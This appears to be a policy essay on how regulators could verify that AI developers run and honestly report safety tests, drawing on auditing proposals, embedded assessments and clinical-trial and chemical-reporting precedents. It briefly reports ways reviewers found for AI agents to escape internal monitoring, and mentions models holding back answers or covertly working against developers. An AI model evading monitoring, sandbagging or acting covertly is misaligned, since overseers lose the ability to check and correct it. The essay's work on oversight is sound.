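Outside evaluators test a company's model and score it, while auditors check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran and reported them fairly. If an evaluator asks a model questions about viruses and it does as well as trained biologists, the public learns what the model can do, but not whether the company already knew. An auditor who reads the company's logs might find that it got the same result earlier and left it out of the system card, or that it never ran the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as covering both jobs, but only checking the company's records shows whether it ran a test.

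### What an evaluator needs to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to the model itself:

- With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This is enough for the virus test if the developer switches off the safeguards. The reasoning helps show whether a model that answered badly did not know the answer or held it back.
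- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. This makes scores less dependent on chance.
- White-box access opens up everything and lets the evaluator train the model further, which can bring out abilities that questions alone would miss.

An evaluator without pre-release access can test only the public product, as the GAO did. Limits on the number of requests may then leave too few answers for a reliable score.

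Evaluators also need time and information. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose that developers share their own test results and methods, so that evaluators could rerun a test and compare scores. That would expose a false score, but the evaluator would still see only the results that the developer chose to share.

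### What an auditor can detect

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | How the auditor checks the company's tests | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Runs its own tests and reads the documents the company provides | Any deliberate concealment |
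| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Reruns a sample of the company's tests, reads samples of logs and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Can examine any record and follows major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Checks hardware and logs that reveal tampering, and inspects without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion |

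Level 1 is the highest level that outside assessors had reached by January 2026, and it involves mostly evaluation work. The auditor relies largely on the company's account of its own testing, so a missing virus result could mean that the model failed the test or that no test was run. Level 2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to catch a company that reports only its favourable results. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, but considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

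Suppose a company ran 40 tests and hid two of the results. If its log lists all 40 tests and a level 2 auditor checks ten at random, the auditor has a 44% chance of picking at least one of the hidden two. If the company also left those two out of the log, the auditor could not find them by checking it, and would have to notice unexplained computing time or hear about the tests from an employee.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has many co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that do this kind of work and stand to gain if companies buy more of it. But the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

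### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first one, which took place in March 2026. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The researcher found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that most of it would escape monitoring. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

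METR and Redwood Research carried out two reviews at OpenAI that summer. In one, between 21 July and 11 August, a researcher from each group examined how OpenAI's agents were monitored. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that stayed on the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored.

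The other review, of the attack on Hugging Face, took six days on site. The researchers could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

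All three reviews concerned monitoring or a single incident, and none set out to check whether a system card had left out a failed test. To check that, evaluators would need the wider access that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend, including internal test results, records of deployment decisions, staff interviews and internal messages. A developer could refuse a request only by giving the evaluator a specific reason. An evaluator could then compare the system card with the internal results and ask the people who ran the tests whether anything was missing.

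Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised a permanent team of outside evaluators desks, company laptops and access similar to that of its own risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
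- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

Transluce's task comes closest to an audit, since it examines OpenAI's own tests. But Mother Jones reports that Transluce will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo may interview, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

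Under its terms, Apollo may publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says the company dropped a bad test run, and Apollo cannot find the record. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a regulator would know there was something to ask about.

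Some developers may avoid outside reviews because a written report can be used as evidence against them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They also warn that developers who can choose when to invite reviewers may invite them when they expect good results.

### Four levels of publication

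Charnock, Williams and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. All four assume that the developer itself receives the full findings.

| What the evaluator publishes | What a regulator can learn from it about a safety test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an outsider looked |
| A statement giving the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review | That an outsider looked, but not what they found |
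| A summary of the findings, the access given and the main limitations | Whether the evaluator reports a failed or missing test, without the evidence |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | The same, with enough detail to judge how reliable the finding is and what the evaluator could have missed |

The second level can reveal more than it seems to if the agreement has an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but not the statement. If the developer uses the clause, the regulator knows that findings exist and that the developer chose to hide them, so the developer can no longer use a possible lack of results as an excuse. It could still argue that publishing would reveal trade secrets, but in the earlier example where every developer had tested and publishing lost a developer 10 points, silence was worth only 10 points, compared with 41.4 where half had not tested.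 The regulator can't draw the same conclusion if the agreement never allowed publication, because developers with good and bad results would then issue the same statement. The regulator therefore also needs to see the terms of the agreement.

Redactions can create the same doubt within a published report. After the monitoring review, OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. CNA reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether an omission was important. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Apollo's terms are better because OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

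Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control the text. They say evaluators should take serious concerns to a senior safety official in the company, then to its board, and to the government only if both fail to respond. They concede that developers may not accept evaluators going to the government while the assessments are voluntary. A regulator would therefore usually learn about a failed test from the public report, if at all.

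### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies respond to outside findings. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, the researchers selected 211 that pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

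They found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if the company announced a measure, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

This study counts a company that quietly fixed a flaw the same as one that ignored it, so the 86% does not measure neglect. Some private findings lead to changes. Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR found it, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers have corrected problems that the British and American institutes found before release. But a regulator cannot assume that a published warning led to a repair. To find out, it would need the company to be required to respond and someone to check the repair. The Belfer Center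 recommends formal mechanisms for both, modelled on those for food, medicines and transport.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. The controls must cover models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from breaking into other systems.

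On 3 December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee should also meet by then to review compliance, but the White House said only that companies "will aim" for this, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

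The accord asks the outsider to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This wording does not require the outsider to compare the system card with the test records, though a diligent auditor might ask to see every virus test, since biosecurity is on the list. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could comply by hiring someone who tests models and never reads a log. OpenAI has presented its agreements with the four organisations as supporting its commitments under the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The auditors may start work a month before the companies have to set the standards for the controls.

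Auditors report to the company's board committee, and the accord does not require them to send anything to the government or the public. If an auditor discovers that a company hid a failed test, the board should learn of it and must make sure the company fixes the problem. The government would know only that the company had an auditor. Because so few people see the findings, the accord gives companies little new reason to avoid testing, though an investigator could still subpoena the auditor's report.

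A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a lawsuit for misleading the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Illinois's SB 315 would require an annual audit, as an early version of California's SB 53 would have.

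### When the audited company chooses and pays

The companies that signed the accord will choose their own auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and so has a stake in the answer.

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants had to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each plant normally chose and paid its own. The researchers changed the rules for about half the plants for two years. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other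 engineers to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the normal rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeated measurements or the separate fund.

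Repeating a measurement should be easier on an AI model than on a chimney, if the company keeps the exact version it tested. A second auditor could rerun the virus test and compare the scores, but this would only check results that someone had reported.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had carried out 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of those that evaluated their models. An evaluator that loses one client may struggle to replace it, and a regulator that wanted to assign auditors at random would have few to choose from.

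Several proposed safeguards do not go as far as random assignment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) mentions minimum conditions that outside evaluators have proposed for themselves on access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when to withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would also rotate evaluators and make them wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also say that from level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

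### Proving that a test ran

A company could also offer technical proof that it ran a particular test on a particular model, so that a regulator would not have to trust the company or its auditor. Such a proof could work in three steps:

1. The company computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of the model's weights, the test questions and the marking program. Changing any of these files changes its fingerprint.
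2. It runs the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot alter or look into while it is working. The enclave checks the fingerprints, runs the test and signs the score with a secret key stored in the chip.
3. The regulator checks the signature against a public key from the chip's manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of the special chip. It shows, without revealing the input data, that a computation produced a stated result, so the company could prove its score and keep the weights secret. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues caution that both tools probably need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

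If the method is sound, the proof shows that this model got this score on this test. The regulator must still check that the fingerprint matches the model the public is using, and decide whether the test was a good one. Such a proof would be very useful when the law requires a named test, because a developer that reported the test without running it could not produce a signed score.

The proof doesn't show whether the company ran other tests. A company could run the virus test four times, get four signed scores and show the regulator only the best. If the enclave numbered its runs and the best score came from the third, the regulator would know there had been two earlier runs. But the company could copy the weights to an ordinary computer, run the test there first and use the enclave only if it liked the result. Every signature would be genuine, and the regulator would have no sign of the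 earlier run.

To rule this out, the regulator would need an account of everything the company's computers had done. At level 3, auditors would track computing power closely enough to find hidden training runs above an agreed size, but a test uses far less computing power. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) to process one token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). A model that uses a trillion parameters and processes 10,000 tokens for each of 500 questions therefore needs about 10¹⁹ operations. That is a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that California uses as its threshold for a frontier model. An accounting system that could detect a hidden training run a thousand times smaller than that threshold would still miss the test, which is 10,000 times smaller than that run.

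Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 to catch even fairly small hidden computing jobs, through logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips and rewards for employees who report unrecorded computing. They guessed in January 2026 that this might be possible by late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. Level 4 would also let an honest developer prove for the first time that it had not run a test, but only for the period since the logging began.

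## Registers of clinical trials

The sponsor of a clinical trial (the company, university or other body responsible for it) often has to enter the trial in a public register before anyone knows the result. If no result is reported later, anyone can see that it is missing, whereas an auditor who suspects a hidden AI test has to search for traces of it. There is much more evidence on how well trial registration works than on any of the AI rules described so far.

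### What journals left out about antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug may go on sale. Companies must register in advance every trial that they intend to use to win approval, as *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains, so the FDA knows about trials that never reach a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the articles that doctors could read. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the main figures:

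| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Judging by the journals, 94% of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA's analysis found that 51% were. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did.

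Most doctors could not have known that the other 23 trials existed, so they could infer nothing from the lack of published articles. A doctor with a list of all 74 trials could have guessed that every unpublished one had gone badly, and would have been right about 22 of the 23.

A bare list of trials would not have exposed the 11 disappointing trials that journals presented as successes. In a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials, which includes these 74, ten negative trials appeared positive when published because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. A reader can't notice a swap without knowing which outcome the researchers originally chose.

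### The journal editors' rule and the 2007 law

A 1997 US law created the register ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors enter a trial's purpose, design and primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the treatment works. Registration became much harder to avoid in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began to require it before the first participant enrolled. Its member journals would not publish a trial that had missed this step, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. Researchers who wanted to publish in these journals therefore had to register a trial before they knew its results.

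Journal editors could not make anyone publish the results of a failed trial. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a legal duty to register many trials and to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of researchers finishing data collection for the primary outcome. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists what a sponsor must post, including how many participants dropped out, the primary and secondary outcomes, and any harmful effects. The law does not cover phase 1 trials, which are the earliest safety trials in people, or small feasibility studies of medical devices.

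Greenberg Traurig points out that these rules do not govern how sponsors design or conduct trials. In the terms of the economic models, they impose a duty to disclose but no duty to test. Such a rule should discourage testing less for drugs than for AI, because companies need trials to get a new drug approved anyway.

### Fewer successes after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

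Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, which is not far below the earlier rate.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and registration was not the only change. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that tougher comparisons explained the drop, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they say their study cannot establish a cause. Registration coincides exactly with the later period, so no analysis of these 55 trials could separate the effect of registration from the effect of the period.

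The study also provides little evidence about unpublished trials, because Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials on the grounds that researchers publish nearly all of them. If registration did cause the fall, it probably worked by stopping researchers from picking a flattering outcome.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* provides better evidence on missing trials. It covers drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Sponsors had posted results on the register for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, but for 10% of the 101 that it did not. Before the law, 10 of the 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished and journals presented another seven misleadingly. Afterwards, journals published all six such trials, one of them misleadingly. Six is a small number, and all the trials in the study supported drugs that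 the FDA approved. A company has less reason to report results fully when its drug has been rejected or abandoned.

### Late results and no fines

Compliance is much worse across all the trials covered by the law. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* cites an analysis in which as many as 59% missed the deadline. Similarly, the researcher Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that about 41% of the trials due had posted results on time.

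Many late results eventually arrive. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the register. The figure is 21.5% in an independent tracker, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The two figures differ partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. FDA staff have to check each trial's files to find out, which also slows enforcement.

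The FDA can act in three steps. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* gives the number of preliminary notices, and the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the formal notices.

| Step | What it means for the sponsor | How often the FDA has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary notice | A request to check and correct a possible violation | 232 times in 13 years |
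| Notice of noncompliance | A public finding of a violation, with 30 days to correct it | Eight times from 2021 to July 2026 |
| Fine | Up to $10,000, and potentially another $10,000 for each day until the sponsor corrects the violation | Never, as of autumn 2026 |

Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

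A year of daily fines would cost a sponsor $3.65 million per trial, and the FDA could have collected more than $120 billion in total, by the tracker's estimate. But the expected fine for ignoring the deadline is close to zero, because a sponsor will probably never receive a formal notice, and if it does, it can usually avoid a fine by posting the results within 30 days.

In March 2026 the FDA sent automated reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting and had suggested the reminders, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania would rather the FDA impose fines. Formal FDA notices do seem to work, and the campaign group UAEM describes them as highly successful in getting sponsors to comply.

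### What a missing result means on a register

A sponsor that has registered and completed a trial can no longer claim that it never ran one, but registration alone doesn't show outsiders what the trial found. Acceleron and Ocugen both received formal notices from the FDA. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes how Acceleron had already published its results in a paywalled journal but had not put them on the register. Ocugen had not posted the results of a trial in which its drug for dry eyes missed its main targets. Someone looking only at the register would have seen no results for either trial.

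Some sponsors have hidden dangerous findings. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. Other trials go unreported through neglect. A company may drop a product for commercial reasons, or a researcher may change laboratories without writing up the results.

Some trial sponsors have no legal duty to post results. In October 2020, 1,468 completed trials run by thirty British universities had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but American law required results from only four of them, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

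How much a reader can infer from a missing result depends on why sponsors leave results out. Suppose 50 of 100 registered trials had bad results. If sponsors leave out 20 of the bad results and two of the good ones, a missing result has a 91% chance of being bad. If they leave out 20 of each through neglect, the chance is 50%, the same as for any trial on the register. The antidepressant trials were close to the first case. A register that includes both drug companies and overworked academics may be closer to the second.

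When disclosure rules are enforced, sponsors have to post their results, so nobody has to guess them. The register makes enforcement easier by listing whom officials should ask. Readers also need to check what sponsors post. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials published in leading journals with their register entries and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74%.

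### Rehearsing a test before registering it

A clinical trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients (the antidepressant trials averaged more than 160 each), clinics to treat them and approval from an ethics committee. A sponsor that dislikes the result needs new patients and perhaps years to try again. An AI developer can run the virus test overnight on its own computers and repeat it the next day without any outsider knowing. Outsiders also rarely have another score to compare. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

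A developer that registers its tests can still cheat by running them privately first. If the score is good, it registers the test as if it had not yet been run, then runs it again. If the score is bad, it registers nothing. The same model with the same settings will score about the same, so the developer knows roughly what the official result will be. A drug company could try this too, but it would have to pay for a second full trial.

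*norregel* (2026), a small academic project testing how well models know figures in Norwegian law, published its plan on 16 October 2026 at 16:18 and began its first trial run less than 13 minutes later. The plan required the list of models to be public before any result. The project saved the list privately ten seconds before that first run, but published it only after finishing the runs and the analysis. It disclosed this, and there is no sign of cheating, but readers have only the author's own files to show that the list came first.

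Unlike academic researchers, AI developers also don't need journals to publish their results. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for mandatory preregistration of AI research, which would need the agreement of publishing venues. That could work for academics, but companies publish their own system cards. A regulator would have to press them to register their tests, for example by refusing to count an unregistered test as evidence that a model is safe. This would give developers a reason to register the tests they expect to pass, but no reason to register the others.

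### Proposals to register AI tests

The most detailed proposal, *PREP-Eval* by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. In the first three, the evaluators set out why they are testing, which methods they will use, how they will analyse the results and who will do what. They then file this plan in a timestamped repository. After collecting and analysing the data, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

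Carro and colleagues respond to two common objections. The first is that planning takes too much work. They reply that discovering a flaw after an expensive test costs more. The second is that a fixed plan prevents exploration. They would allow any departure from the plan that the evaluators explain. Evaluators can also keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted outsider, which matters when a test's questions could help someone make a weapon.

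They recognise the rehearsal problem, which they call covert "post-registration", and propose letting outsiders comment on the plan and request changes before the test. If a regulator adds 50 new virus questions, a developer can no longer predict its exact result from its private score on the old ones. But it can still make a good estimate, because a model that did well on several hundred questions will probably do well on 50 similar ones. The regulator would do better to choose most of the questions itself and keep them secret until the run.

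*PREP-Eval* does not yet have its own register. Carro and colleagues consider it a poor fit for very fast, routine or purely exploratory tests, which make up much of a developer's safety testing.

Another project, PRML, focuses on proving when a plan was made. An evaluator writes details such as the measure, the data and the pass mark in a file, then has an independent service timestamp a digital fingerprint of the file. The *PRML* page on the funding site Manifund says this proves only that the pass mark came before the timestamp. The method does not yet tie the plan to the run that followed, and it can't rule out an earlier run.

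PRML's developer also looked at 29 published case studies from a Singapore testing scheme that asks participants to publish their pass marks. Only three gave enough information for a reader to work out what would have counted as a pass. According to the page, the preregistration field in *Evaluation Cards* was empty for all 635 benchmarks covered. Preregistration is rare, though some evaluators may have registered plans elsewhere.

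*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals more directly with hidden runs. It aims to stop researchers from trying different models and settings until one gives the answer they want. The researchers first tested 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the same procedure for future mid-tier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, then applied it to the first one released, Grok 4.20, and to five later ones. Because none of these models had been released when the procedure was registered, the researchers could not have tested them beforehand.

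An AI developer could run a safety test before registering it, because it has its own models months before anyone else. To prevent this, it would have to register its tests before training began. Even then, it could test early versions in private and adjust the model until it passed. That may be harmless if the adjustments make the model safer, but not if they only teach it to do well on the registered questions.

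The other design counts every attempt against a fixed limit on risk. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for auditing AI systems that do research. Evaluators decide in advance how much risk of a false success they will accept, and each audit they start uses up part of that allowance, even if they never finish it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. A developer that can quietly make four attempts has about a 19% chance of at least one pass. To keep the total risk within 5%, a regulator could make each attempt hard enough that a dangerous model passes only 1.25% of the time.

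*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes registering models instead of tests. Developers would have to share the results of any evaluations they had run, but would not have to run particular ones until better tests existed. A regulator would learn which models exist and receive many results. But the proposal follows the approach of President Biden's 2023 order and would have the same gap, because a developer that never ran the virus test would have no result to report.

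### What a register of AI tests would have to log

A register that exposed both rehearsals and missing results would need more than a plan and a final score:

| What the developer logs | When | What it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, the questions or a fingerprint of them, the safeguards in place, the marking rule, the pass mark and the planned number of runs | Before the first run | A pass mark or marking rule chosen to suit the score |
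| A numbered entry for every run, including trial runs and crashes | Automatically, when the run starts | Repeated attempts with only the best one reported |
| The full result, or the reason there is none | By a fixed deadline | A hidden bad result |
| Every change from the plan, with the reason | With the result | A switch to a more flattering measure |

Someone other than the developer would have to keep the log of safety test runs, or the developer could edit it. Each run has to be logged when it starts, because a developer that logs only finished runs could stop a run as soon as the score looked bad and leave it out of the log.

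As with the technical proofs described earlier, a developer could still rehearse a test on a computer outside the logging system. But a law could make it a violation to run a listed test without logging it. An employee who saw an unlogged virus test would then have a definite violation to report, whatever the score was.

The register would also need a list of compulsory tests. Otherwise the regulator could not tell whether a developer that registered nothing had run no tests or had run them all in secret. The regulator could open an entry for each compulsory test as soon as a developer announced a new model, and an entry still empty on release day would be a violation whether the developer had skipped the test or hidden the result. Developers could run other tests without registering them, which would keep thousands of minor checks out of the register and avoid discouraging developers from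 making them.

The American experience with clinical trials suggests that AI developers should have to report test results before they release a model, because they may replace it within the year that the law allows for trial results. Fines should start on the day a developer misses the deadline, instead of 30 days after a notice that the regulator may never send. An AI law should also use a simple test, such as the computing power used in training, to decide which models it covers, so that officials can ask for missing results without first studying each model's files.

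## Unreported chemical studies and the 1991 amnesty

Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a new drug, but American chemical companies have often been free to sell substances that nobody had tested. If a chemical company finds signs of serious danger, however, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires it to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The section took effect on 1 January 1977, so it provides almost fifty years of experience with a duty to disclose without a general duty to test.

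### What companies have to report

Congress wanted an early warning system. In *Toxic Substances*, Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), former EPA officials and specialists, recall that makers of vinyl chloride had been slow to disclose that it caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

The duty applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. According to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, a company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment" must inform EPA "immediately", unless it knows that EPA already has the information. In its guidance, EPA interprets "immediately" to mean within 30 calendar days for most information. Before 2003, the limit was 15 working days. Companies must report emergencies by telephone at once, and have 90 days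 to report non-emergency contamination.

The reporting duty covers small companies and research and development, so a company has to report an alarming result even for a chemical it never sells. Employees share the duty, but they can meet it by telling a designated supervisor if the company has a proper procedure. The company must then tell them whether it reported the information to EPA and, if it didn't, remind them of their right to do so themselves.

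Section 8(e) requires companies to report only evidence of danger. EPA may therefore receive no report from a company that never tested a chemical, one that tested it and found no danger, or one that is illegally hiding a danger.

For decades EPA had little power to find out which of these it was dealing with. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) explains that the act did not require routine testing. To require a test, EPA first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that many people or much of the environment might be exposed to it, and then issue a formal rule. It often needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. A single rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost up to $234,000. An earlier GAO fact sheet counted only 22 chemicals for which EPA had received complete test data since 1976, while tens of thousands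 were on the market.

A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any toxicity data it had, but it did not have to generate any. About half of the early notices contained no toxicity data.

### The offer of 1991

By 1990 EPA suspected that companies were withholding studies they should have reported. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes how some companies reasoned. If a study found extra tumours in rats, a company would weigh the finding against everything else it knew about the chemical, decide that the risk was small, and report nothing. EPA insisted that a company should report such a result before weighing it against other evidence, because the law requires only reasonable support, not proof.

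Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high fines discouraged them from going through their old files. EPA denied the first charge but acted on the second. On 1 February 1991 it opened a one-time Compliance Audit Program with these terms:

- The company searched its files and submitted every study that it should have reported.
- It paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million.
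- It accepted that each study it submitted was a violation and gave up its right to a hearing. In return, EPA would impose no further penalty for reporting those studies late.
- A company official certified that the final report was complete. If EPA later found a reportable study that the company had left out, the ordinary fines applied.

The 1991 amnesty greatly reduced penalties but did not fully waive them. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 per day of delay, so a study that was one year late could in theory cost a company more than $9 million. Companies originally had until October 1991 to submit their studies, but EPA later extended the deadline to 28 February 1992.

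In a memo on a later case, EPA noted that several companies had paid the maximum fine of $1 million. To reach that maximum, a company had to submit at least 67 studies, or 167 if none involved humans. Until they submitted those studies, EPA could not have told these companies from others that had nothing to report.

The number of studies is weaker evidence of how dangerous the chemicals were. Companies had good reason to submit studies they were unsure they had to report, because $6,000 was a small price for avoiding a daily fine, and a company that had reached the cap could submit more at no extra cost. Some companies may also have misunderstood the duty to report. Companies could submit only studies they had, so the program did not reveal the dangers of chemicals that nobody had tested.

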